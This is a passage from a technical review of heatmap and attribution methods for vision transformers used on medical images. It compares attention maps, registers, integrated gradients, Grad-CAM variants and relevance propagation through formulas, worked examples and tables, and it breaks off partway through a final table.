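The background in the X-ray example lowered the score but still appeared on the map. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens to the most prominent input. Their test removes the word or image region with the largest weight, ignoring its sign. If the weight is positive, removing the input should make the model less confident in its prediction. If the model becomes more confident, the explanation has the direction of the input's effect wrong, and the test counts a violation.

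Attention weights are never negative, so a violation here means that the region with the most attention was holding the prediction back. Liu and colleagues ran the test on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, news articles from AG News, and questions about photographs from VQA 2.0. They compared raw attention with attention multiplied by its gradient, and with two partial versions that kept only the size or only the sign of the gradient:

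| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

On the photographs, the region with the most attention counted against the answer 40 percent of the time, while random guessing would get the direction wrong 50 percent of the time. Multiplying attention by the full gradient nearly eliminated these cases. Each partial version of the gradient removed some of them, so the gradient seems to help both by picking more influential regions and by showing whether they count for or against the answer.

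Other common tests of faithfulness missed the problem. On two of the visual question-answering models, raw attention had violation rates of about 40 percent but still scored well when Liu and colleagues removed or kept larger groups of regions. A few helpful regions in the group can hide that the top one was harmful. The top region matters most to a doctor who looks first at the brightest spot.

The result has limits. The text classifiers were recurrent and convolutional networks with one attention layer, and violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers. For attention multiplied by its gradient, the violation rate was 14 percentage points higher on the transformers they tested than on the simpler models. Removing a region can also disrupt a model's prediction merely because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data, so Liu and colleagues averaged over three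 ways of removing inputs to reduce this risk. The test is also fair only if people read a bright region as evidence for the prediction. Someone who reads it as "the network took information from here" is not misled about the direction of the region's effect, but learns less from the map.

### Artifact tokens and registers

Vision transformers have a further problem that researchers debating attention in language models did not anticipate. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attention maps of many networks contain a few very bright specks in empty parts of the image, such as plain sky or a blank wall. The specks appeared in networks trained with labels, with captions, and on images alone.

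In the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, the specks coincided with tokens whose vectors were about ten times as long as those of the other tokens. About 2 percent of tokens had these long vectors, which appeared near layer 15 of 40, on patches that looked almost identical to their neighbours.

Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what these vectors contained. The classifiers recovered a patch's position less accurately from an outlier token (22.8 percent) than from a normal one (41.7 percent). But on a set of aircraft photographs, they identified the type of aircraft 79.1 percent of the time from one outlier token, compared with 17.1 percent from a normal token. The researchers propose that the network learns which patches carry little information and reuses their tokens to store facts about the whole image.

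This means that high attention to a patch doesn't show that the network uses the part of the image beneath it. When the class token attends to an outlier, it may well be collecting information that the network uses, but that information came from elsewhere in the image. X-rays have large uniform areas, such as the air around the body, so they may have many patches where this can happen. A bright speck in the corner of the map could then mean that the classifier relies on a marker or that it stores a summary of the lungs there, and the map looks the same in both cases.

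Darcet and colleagues solve this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. Registers don't correspond to any part of the image, and the network discards them at the end. When they trained networks with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches. One register was enough to remove the visible specks, but they settled on four. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

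That remedy requires retraining the network. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided this by tracing the outliers to their source. In a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, a family of networks trained on images with captions, fewer than ten neurons in a feed-forward layer consistently had large values at the outliers. Jiang and colleagues could move the bright specks anywhere in the image by copying those values to other positions. They could also move the specks out of the image into one added token, which cleans up the attention map of an existing network.

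Moving the outliers into the added token left the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at 71.3 percent. Deleting them cut accuracy by about 20 percent. The network therefore needs the stored information, but its location has little effect on accuracy. An attention map can lose its brightest regions while the network classifies equally well. This is a stronger result than Jain and Wallace's shuffling because the network itself computes the new weights.

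Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated Darcet and colleagues' experiments in 2026 and confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2, including the benefit of registers. Other claims depended on the network. Long vectors also appear in small networks, and OpenCLIP's Base model had at least as many as its much larger Huge model. In the Large version of DINOv2, they found a patch that drew much attention without having an unusually long vector. Developers who want to rule out artifacts therefore need to inspect the attention weights as well as the vector lengths. In Swin and PVT, which process the image at several resolutions, the long vectors carry different kinds of information. The cause of the artifacts remains unexplained.

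These experiments used everyday photographs, so they don't show how common artifacts are in medical classifiers. A developer can check a particular network by adding a register with Jiang and colleagues' method and comparing the maps before and after. If a speck vanishes while the predictions stay the same, the network was probably using that spot for storage.

### Small changes to the image

A useful attention map should stay stable under small changes to the image, but Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* that the maps of vision transformers can fail to do so. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3 percent, and chose the changes to do as much damage as possible. The heatmaps then highlighted the wrong part of the image.

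Their remedy is to add random noise to the image and then remove it with a second network before classification, which also removes most of the deliberate changes. They prove that, with enough noise, any alteration below a certain size leaves the most attended patches and the prediction nearly unchanged.

The experiments are less useful for comparing attention with other heatmaps. For the same network under attack, Hu and colleagues report a different classification accuracy for each heatmap method, from 0.78 with raw attention to 0.82 with Transformer Attribution, the method of Chefer and colleagues. Drawing a heatmap doesn't change a prediction, so unless the attacks differed, these figures are a weak basis for ranking the methods. Many of the attacks also changed the prediction, and in those cases a change in the heatmap may correctly reflect that the network now relies on something else.

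Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same fragility in explanations of other deep networks, so it is not unique to attention. In a hospital, deliberate attacks are less of a worry than ordinary variation in exposure, positioning and equipment. Testing a map with a worst-case attack doesn't measure how much it changes from one scanner to the next.

### The case for attention maps

The best argument for attention maps is that the weights are part of the computation. They show exactly which tokens the class token drew on in a given head, so they are useful for studying what individual heads do. But it is misleading to average the heads, project the result onto the image, and present it as the reason for a diagnosis.

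Attention maps also take little computation, which is why some medical researchers choose them. In *Optimizing deep learning models for glaucoma screening with vision transformers*, Sangchocanonta, Pooprasert and colleagues (2025) wanted a system for Thailand, where most eye specialists work in the capital and the larger hospitals. They replaced a convolutional network with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, partly because DeiT-S produces its own heatmaps, whereas the convolutional network needed Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. After they adapted the training images, DeiT-S had an area under the curve for glaucoma of 84.53 percent (100 is perfect), compared with 84.70 percent for the convolutional network.

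Most of that saving has little to do with heatmaps, however, because DeiT-S needs about 4.6 billion arithmetic operations per image and the convolutional network needs 8.7 billion. A basic gradient map adds one backward pass, and Bastings and Filippova point out that it takes a single line of code. The extra computation could matter on a very weak device or for millions of images. For one patient's scan it is negligible, and a hospital that can run the classifier can usually compute the gradient too.

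Sangchocanonta and colleagues also report that the attention maps highlighted the rim of the optic disc and notches in it, where specialists look for glaucoma. This makes the maps plausible but doesn't establish that the classifier used those features. The training images were also close-ups of the disc, so the maps had little else to highlight.

Some attention maps are sharp. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, learns from images without labels. Darcet and colleagues report that the map from its last attention layer highlights coherent parts of the scene and often traces an object's outline. DINO is also the only network in their comparison without artifacts. Researchers have used such networks to find objects in unannotated photographs, and a similar map could help to outline an organ or a suspicious region in a scan.

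For that purpose, the map only has to highlight the right region. It can't explain a diagnosis, because DINO doesn't make one. If developers keep DINO fixed and train a disease classifier on top of it, the training doesn't change the attention map.

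## Computing gradient attributions on a vision transformer

A gradient attribution changes when developers train a new classifier on top of the same network, while DINO's attention map does not. Many gradient methods don't use attention weights, and they differ mainly in where they take the gradient and what they multiply it by.

### Gradients at the pixels

Plain saliency, the oldest method, takes the size of the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to every input value:

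$$M = \left|\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x}\right|$$

On the ViT-B/16, one forward and one backward pass give 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 gradient values, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An X-ray's three channels are copies, so brightening a pixel changes all three. To show the effect of that change, the software has to add the three gradients before dropping the sign. Without the sign, a bright spot on the map may mark a pixel that raises the score or one that lowers it.

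Saliency maps tend to look like random speckle. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) attribute this to erratic variation in the gradients across the image, which they say keeps pixel-level maps from being class-specific in practice.

Input times gradient multiplies each value by its own gradient and needs no extra passes. On a transformer, developers can apply it to tokens instead of pixels. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, write the score of token *i* as

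$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_{ij}}\, x_{ij}$$

where *j* runs over the token's 768 entries. The output is 196 signed values, one per patch. The tokens can come from any layer, and the choice involves a compromise. Early tokens still correspond closely to their patches, but the gradient has to pass back through almost the whole network. Late tokens avoid that but already contain information from elsewhere in the image. Mehri and colleagues add up the maps from every layer, or from the middle layer onward. With the second option, input times gradient was among the better methods in their tests, which included a network trained on bone X-rays.

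SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging over *N* noisy copies of the image:

$$M = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s_c(x + \varepsilon_n)}{\partial x}, \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Erratic parts of the gradient tend to cancel, while consistent parts remain. The number of passes grows with *N*. The result describes a range of noisy images close to the X-ray, not just the X-ray itself.

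### Integrated gradients

These three methods all fail when a score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network that computes *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1), so the output rises with *x* until it reaches 1 and then stays flat.

At *x* = 0 the output is 0, and at *x* = 2 it is 1, so the input affects the output. But the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0, so saliency and input times gradient both give 0. SmoothGrad also gives 0 unless the noise is large enough to push *x* below 1. An X-ray classifier could behave like this if a heart were so enlarged that slightly narrowing it would not lower the score.

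Integrated gradients avoids the problem by starting from a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the path in the example runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by 2 − 0 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in output.

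The attributions always add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. In the example, five steps evaluate the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 and give 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, which is a fifth too low. With 101 steps the result is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of the score difference, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off.

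Passing this check shows only that the arithmetic is accurate. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

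### Choosing a baseline for a medical image

The factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) means that a pixel with the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however strongly it affects the score. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that this happens with any constant baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for photographs because it signifies that no object is present, and they also used one for retinal photographs.

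But in many medical images, black carries information. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin photographs because dark colour is a strong sign of melanoma, and the formula would give the lesion no importance. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe the same failure in pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where low values can mean normal muscle contractions are missing. They also cite X-rays of a collapsed lung, where the sign of disease may be an absent lung boundary.

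Suppose a pixel in the air around a collapsed lung has a brightness of 0.05, where healthy lung would have 0.30. A black baseline multiplies the averaged gradient by only 0.05, so the region that matters most would nearly disappear from the attribution map. A healthy-lung baseline multiplies the averaged gradient by −0.25, which is five times as large in magnitude.

A baseline of zeros can be a mid-grey image instead of a black one if the zeros are set after normalisation. Nishankar and colleagues follow the common practice of subtracting the average colour of ImageNet photographs before an image enters the network. Two developers can both report a "zero baseline" and get different maps because one set the zeros before this subtraction and the other after it.

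Using blurred images or random noise as baselines avoids a single fixed value, but networks have rarely seen similar images in training. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) makes the same criticism of black images. Expected gradients, another variant, averages attributions over baselines drawn from the training data. These baselines are realistic, but Geiger and colleagues object that they show other people's anatomy, so the path from one to the patient's image passes through implausible blends.

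They instead propose using a healthy version of the patient's own scan as the baseline, produced by a generative model. It should have almost no evidence for the disease, look realistic and stay close to the original image. They prove that the largest possible error in the map is proportional to the baseline's distance from a perfect healthy version. This is a worst-case bound, so a closer baseline could still give a worse map for a particular patient. On three medical data sets, generated baselines did better than the standard ones.

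The proposal suits a doctor who wants to know which part of the disease raised the score, but it could mislead a developer looking for shortcuts. Integrated gradients gives zero to every pixel that the generator leaves unchanged. If the generator repairs the lung but keeps the metal marker at the edge of the film, the map cannot show that the classifier used the marker. The developer can catch some of these cases by running the classifier on the generated image, because a score that stays high after the disease is gone comes from something else.

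### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM takes gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. In a convolutional network, such a layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid showing how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on this family of methods and find that most share one form. They add up the feature maps with a weight for each, and differ mainly in how they choose the weights. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient over the *Z* positions of the map:

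$$\alpha_k = \frac1Z \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Draelos and Carin found a fault in the averaging. Take a single feature map with values of 4 and 1 at two positions, and gradients of −1 and 3. Multiplying position by position gives −4 and 3, so the first position lowers the score and the second raises it. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and gives 4 and 1, which makes the harmful position the brightest. Their alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging:

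$$M = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. If a convolutional network passes its last feature maps straight to one fully connected layer, HiResCAM's values are the terms that the network adds to get the score, apart from a constant, so the map is certain to highlight the positions that raised the score. If the network first averages each feature map, every position in a map has the same gradient, and HiResCAM and Grad-CAM agree.

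In photographs, Grad-CAM's highlights were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. In one case, Grad-CAM suggested that a network had recognized a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the scene had contributed. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) extends both methods to three-dimensional chest scans and attributes misplaced highlights to the same averaging.

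HiResCAM's guarantee applies to positions in the feature map. It extends to the image only if each position corresponds to the image area beneath it, which is roughly true in convolutional networks. This may not hold in a vision transformer, where some tokens store information about the whole image. The guarantee also requires the last feature maps to feed the classifier directly, and the transformer's class token breaks this condition.

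Nishankar and colleagues timed these methods on eight networks, seven of them transformers or related designs:

| Method | Backward passes | Output | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | One value per pixel | 31.9 ms |
| Input × gradient | 1 | One value per pixel or token | 22.1 ms |
| SmoothGrad | 1 per noisy copy | One value per pixel | 20.9 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 1 per step | One value per pixel | 479.6 ms |
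| Grad-CAM | 1 | One value per grid position | 26.5 ms |

The timings do not include HiResCAM, but it needs the same passes as Grad-CAM. The small differences in the table mean little. SmoothGrad repeats the saliency calculation on several copies of the image, so it is unlikely to be faster than saliency, and the gap probably reflects how the software ran. Integrated gradients really is much slower, because it needs many passes. Attention rollout took 41.0 ms on the ViT-B/16, so attention maps have no clear speed advantage.

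### Two calculations called Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last feature maps. The classifier in a standard vision transformer discards the final patch tokens, so, as Chefer and colleagues point out, the gradient is zero for all of them. Grad-CAM would produce a blank map there, so implementers apply it at an earlier point in the network, though not all at the same one.

| | Attention version | Patch-token version |
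|---|---|---|
| Used by | Chefer and colleagues | Nishankar and colleagues |
| Feature maps | The class token's last-layer attention to the patches, one map per head | The patch tokens as they enter the last layer's attention, one map per token entry |
| Number of maps in ViT-B/16 | 12 | 768 |
| Weight of each map | Average gradient of the score with respect to that head's attention weights | Average gradient with respect to that entry over all patches |
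| Patch with no last-layer attention | Always scores zero | Can score high |

The patch-token version works because the class token still collects information from the patches in the last layer, so their keys and values affect the score.

When Grad-CAM is applied to attention, averaging the gradients can remove most of the information they add. In the small X-ray classifier described earlier, the lesion, text marker and background had attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and gradients of 3, 0.2 and −1. The average gradient is 0.73, so Grad-CAM gives 0.15, 0.37 and 0.22. The marker is still the brightest region and the lesion the dimmest, as in the attention map. For fractures, the average gradient is 0.33, which gives the same map after rescaling. With 12 heads, the method can give more weight to heads that help a particular class, which makes the map class-specific, but within each head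 it still ranks the patches by attention alone.

The patch-token version has nearly the opposite fault. It averages the gradient over all patches, and because each head's attention weights sum to one, the average retains almost no information about how the last layer divided its attention. Suppose that the class token gives two patches 0.9 and 0.1 of its attention, that one feature has values of 1 and 3 at those patches, and that each unit of the feature reaching the class token raises the score by 2. The patches then contribute 1.8 and 0.6 to the score. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradients at the patches are 1.8 and 0.2, which average 1, so Grad-CAM gives 1 and 3. The second patch is brighter although it contributed a third as much. HiResCAM would preserve how the attention was divided, because it multiplies the gradient by the feature value at each patch.

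Publications call both calculations "Grad-CAM". Chefer and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did worse than plain attention, while Nishankar and colleagues recommend it as a low-compute default for locating objects with most vision transformers. Their tests differed, and each finding applies only to the calculation tested. Results can also vary for nominally the same version. When Nishankar and colleagues rewrote the patch-token version in minimal code and ran it on fewer images, a score for how much the map changes under slight noise fell from 1.94 to 0.27 on the ViT-B/16. Readers of a medical paper therefore can't tell what a transformer's "Grad-CAM" heatmap shows unless the paper names the layer and the software.

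### Why Grad-CAM++ can become unstable

Grad-CAM++, the variant that the Thai glaucoma researchers had used with their convolutional network, replaces the plain average with a separate weight for each position:

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 s_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 s_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\, \dfrac{\partial^3 s_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

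Nishankar and colleagues propose that the denominator makes the weights unstable in transformers. Under global attention, where every patch can exchange information with every other, the sum in the denominator collects many terms of differing sign. These can cancel the first term and bring the denominator close to zero, so that a small change in the image produces a large change in the weights. Ordinary Grad-CAM doesn't have this denominator because it only averages gradients.

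A test measured how much the maps changed when slight noise was added to 100 images. On the ViT-B/16, the median change was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++. The maps for a few images changed far more, by up to 523, and 12 images gave no usable map. On Swin, which computes attention within small windows, the median was 0.18 for both methods.

Grad-CAM++ is clearly unstable on the ViT-B/16, but the explanation is less certain. Nishankar and colleagues did not measure the denominator, and Grad-CAM++ was also stable on PVT-v2, even though each position in that network attends to a shrunken version of the whole image. Besides the type of attention, the layer also differed between models. They took derivatives before the last attention layer on the ViT-B/16, but at the final feature map, after all the attention layers, on Swin. Derivatives at that point depend only on the pooling and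 classification steps that follow, so the size of the attention windows cannot directly affect the denominator. The difference in layer may therefore explain part of the result.

### What integrated gradients cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that, for some purposes, completeness makes integrated gradients less trustworthy than a plain gradient.

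Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The theorem concerns whether someone who sees only the attribution can tell how the score behaves when one feature changes within some distance of its present value.

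Suppose two models have a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A is the straight line 0.6*x*. Model B rises from 0 to 0.9 at *x* = 0.7, then falls to 0.6 at *x* = 1. Both go from 0 to 0.6, so by completeness the input's attribution is 0.6 in each. But raising the input by 0.1 would increase A's score by 0.06 and, if the decline continues, reduce B's by 0.1. This difference is visible in the plain gradients at *x* = 1, which are 0.6 for A and −1 for B, but not in the attributions.

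Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours, under two conditions. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question, and the family of possible models must be rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are. They treat reading an attribution as a test between the two behaviours and prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

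where sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case success rates on models with and without the behaviour it is meant to detect. Tossing a coin achieves equality. A positive attribution therefore does not guarantee that increasing a feature raises the score, and a zero does not guarantee that the feature is irrelevant. The function min(*x*, 1) shows a related mismatch. An attribution of 1 at *x* = 2 correctly accounts for the rise from the baseline, yet lowering the input to 1.5 would change nothing.

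The theorem concerns what holds for every model in a rich family. It doesn't prove that integrated gradients fails on a particular trained classifier, since training may rule out the cases where it fails. But attributions can be wrong even for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random, the sign of the attribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time under certain choices of baseline.

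They also tested trained networks on three collections of small images, including handwritten digits and clothing. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing at predicting the effect of changing single pixels. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which the theorem does not cover, also performed close to random guessing. The networks were small and convolutional, and one pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier, so the experiment is weak evidence about how these methods perform on regions of an X-ray in a vision transformer.

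The attributions still account correctly for the difference between the image and the baseline, which may be what a doctor wants to know if the baseline is a good healthy version of the scan. Methods that are complete and linear also describe a linear model correctly. A plain gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently tiny change in a feature matters. For larger changes, developers can alter the feature and rerun the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a classifier's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. That figure assumes the developer doesn't know which alteration to try. A developer who already suspects a metal marker can swap it for another and needs only one more run per image.

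## Combining gradients with attention

Developers can take the gradient of a class score with respect to the attention weights instead of the pixels. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives gradient-weighted attention, which, unlike an attention map, is specific to a class and distinguishes positive from negative contributions.

In the small X-ray classifier described earlier, the attention gradients for "disease" are the pushes per unit of attention. Suppose that the classifier also computes a "healthy" score, with different pushes:

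| Region | Attention | "Disease" gradient | Product | "Healthy" gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Text marker | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Background | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

The lesion now ranks first for "disease", although the attention map ranked it last. For "healthy", the background ranks first and the lesion counts against the class. The attention is the same for both classes, so the difference comes entirely from the gradients. In this tiny network, the products also add up to the scores, 0.4 and 0.3. A ViT-B/16 has 144 tables of such products, and the methods below differ mainly in how they reduce these tables to one map.

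### Transformer-MM

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, designed Transformer-MM for networks that process images and text together, but it also works on an ordinary vision transformer. One forward pass produces the attention weights, and one backward pass from the chosen logit produces their gradients. In each layer, the software multiplies every head's attention table by its gradients, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the *H* heads:

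$$\bar A = \frac1H \sum_h \big(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\big)^+$$

It then works upward from the first layer, starting with the identity matrix and updating

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The map is the class token's row of the final *R*, without the class token's own entry. The update is the same as multiplying by *I* + *Ā*, so Transformer-MM is attention rollout with gradient-weighted attention instead of plain attention, and without the halving. For the small classifier, the "disease" map gives 0.6 to the lesion, 0.1 to the marker and 0 to the background, and the "healthy" map gives them 0, 0.25 and 0.45.

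Keeping the earlier *R* in the sum is essential. When Chefer and colleagues kept only *ĀR* at each layer of a network that finds objects in photographs, the average precision of the resulting object outlines fell from 13.1 to 0.1. Without the earlier *R*, the map loses everything that reached the top through a residual connection. The drop could be smaller in a plain classifier, because this network also has a second kind of attention, between its queries and the image.

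"Gradient attention rollout" is a looser name for the same idea, and some implementations average the heads before they remove negative values. If one head's product for a patch is 0.6 and another's is −0.5, Transformer-MM gives the patch 0.3, while averaging first gives 0.05. Grad-SAM, a method for language models, also keeps only positive gradients, but it averages the products over layers instead of multiplying the layers. Averaging over layers is simpler, but it treats a token in layer 12 as if it still contained only its original patch.

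### Transformer Attribution

Transformer Attribution came first and is more complicated. In the formula for *Ā*, it uses a relevance score for the attention weight instead of the weight itself, and it calculates that score by working backward through the whole network.

The chosen class starts with a relevance of 1. At each learned layer, Chefer and colleagues divide the relevance of every output *i* among the inputs *j* in proportion to what each input contributed, counting only positive contributions:

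$$R_j = \sum_i R_i \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, c_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\, c_{ik})}$$

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is the value of input *j* multiplied by its learned weight for output *i*. If an output with relevance 1 is the sum of 3, 1 and −2, its inputs receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Residual connections and the product of attention and values need separate treatment, because both of their inputs depend on the image. Suppose a residual connection adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1. Proportional shares of a relevance of 1 would then be 1,000 and −999, and numbers of this size swamp everything else on the map. In a product, each factor would receive the full relevance, so the total would double. A normalization step corrects both problems. For inputs *u* and *v* it rescales the relevances of *u* to

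$$\bar R^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{\left|\sum R^u\right|}{\left|\sum R^u\right| + \left|\sum R^v\right|} \cdot \frac{\sum R^{\text{out}}}{\sum R^u}$$

and does the same for *v*. The total now always equals the relevance that came in. In the residual example, each input receives about 0.5. That is tidy, but the −999 had almost cancelled the other term and now has a positive share.

The final multiplication can also produce wrong signs. If each value vector in the small X-ray classifier is a single number, its push, the attention weights for the lesion, marker and background have relevances of 0.75, 0.125 and −0.375. Multiplying by the gradients gives 2.25, 0.025 and 0.375. The background's product is positive because its relevance and gradient are both negative. It therefore appears brighter than the marker, even though it lowers the score. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) raise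 a similar objection in *AttnLRP*, that the method approximates a squared relevance. In a full network, the positive-only rule removes many negative values before this step, so the error may be less common.

The ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, used a ViT-Base on ImageNet. Two tests removed pixels in order of their scores and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The third measured overlap with object outlines.

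| Version | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Without gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| One layer near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |
| Without relevance (Transformer-MM) | 17.32 | 54.61 | not tested |

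Leaving out the relevance scores makes almost no difference, and they require a custom version of every layer in the network, so Chefer and colleagues advise dropping them. Leaving out the gradients reduces performance more, though still by only one or two points. These figures probably understate what gradients add, because they were measured on the class that the network predicted. In most ImageNet photographs that class is the main object, which a class-agnostic map can find. Gradients matter much more when a doctor asks about a second diagnosis on the same X-ray.

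### When a patch disappears

Gradient times attention assumes that the other attention weights stay fixed. But if developers mask attention to a patch, softmax divides that patch's share among the remaining patches. In the small classifier, masking the marker raises the lesion's attention from 0.2 to 0.4 and the background's from 0.3 to 0.6. The "disease" score then rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Region | Gradient × attention | Fall in "disease" score when masked | Gradient through the softmax |
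|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Text marker | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Background | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.42 |

The marker's small positive product therefore has the wrong sign for predicting how removing the marker would change the score. The marker adds 0.1 to the score, but it takes up half of the attention, which would raise the score more if it went to the other two regions.

The last column corrects the sign by taking the gradient one step earlier, at the score *z* that enters the softmax. With *g* for the attention gradient and *s* for the class score,

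$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j} = a_j\,(g_j - s)$$

A patch now gets a positive value only if its push is above the attention-weighted average, which in this network equals the class score of 0.4. The marker's push is 0.2, so its value is negative. Masking patch *j* lowers the score by exactly the patch's value divided by 1 − *a*ⱼ, so with one layer and one head, the sign of the value always matches the sign of this drop. With 12 layers, masking a patch also changes what all the later layers compute, so the signs may not match.

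Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The products add up to the class score, so they show how the network arrived at 0.4. The gradients through the softmax add up to zero, so they can't divide up the score, but they indicate whether it would rise or fall without a region. A developer who suspects that the marker is inflating the disease score needs these gradients.

### How AttnLRP handles softmax

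AttnLRP also works backward from the class score, but Achtibat and colleagues wrote new rules for the operations inside attention. For the product of attention weights *A* and values *V*, with output *O*, they give half of each term to each factor:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\, R(O_{jp})$$

They show that this is also the Shapley division with a baseline of zero. If relevance starts at the "disease" score of 0.4, the attention weights for the lesion, marker and background receive 0.3, 0.05 and −0.15, and the values receive the same amounts.

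The values' share goes straight to the patches. The attention weights' share has to pass through the softmax, where the rule is

$$R(z_j) = z_j \Big( R(a_j) - a_j \sum_m R(a_m) \Big)$$

The bracket is 0.26, −0.05 and −0.21, exactly half of the gradient through the softmax, so its signs match those from masking. The rule then multiplies this by *z*, which can be negative. Adding 1 to all three values of *z* would leave the attention weights and the prediction unchanged but change all three relevances. A region's colour on an AttnLRP map therefore need not match the effect of masking it.

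An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the values, which gives 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3 again. *HiLRP* (2026) measured relevance preservation at 0.82 for CP-LRP but only 0.29 for AttnLRP. AttnLRP located objects better on a ViT-B, but *HiLRP* describes AttnLRP's maps as a contrast-enhancing heuristic because they no longer divide up the logit.

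The softmax rule accounts for little of AttnLRP's success on images. Achtibat and colleagues removed patches from ImageNet photographs, highest-scoring first and then lowest-scoring first, and measured the area between the two resulting curves for a ViT-B/16. A larger area means a more faithful map.

| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
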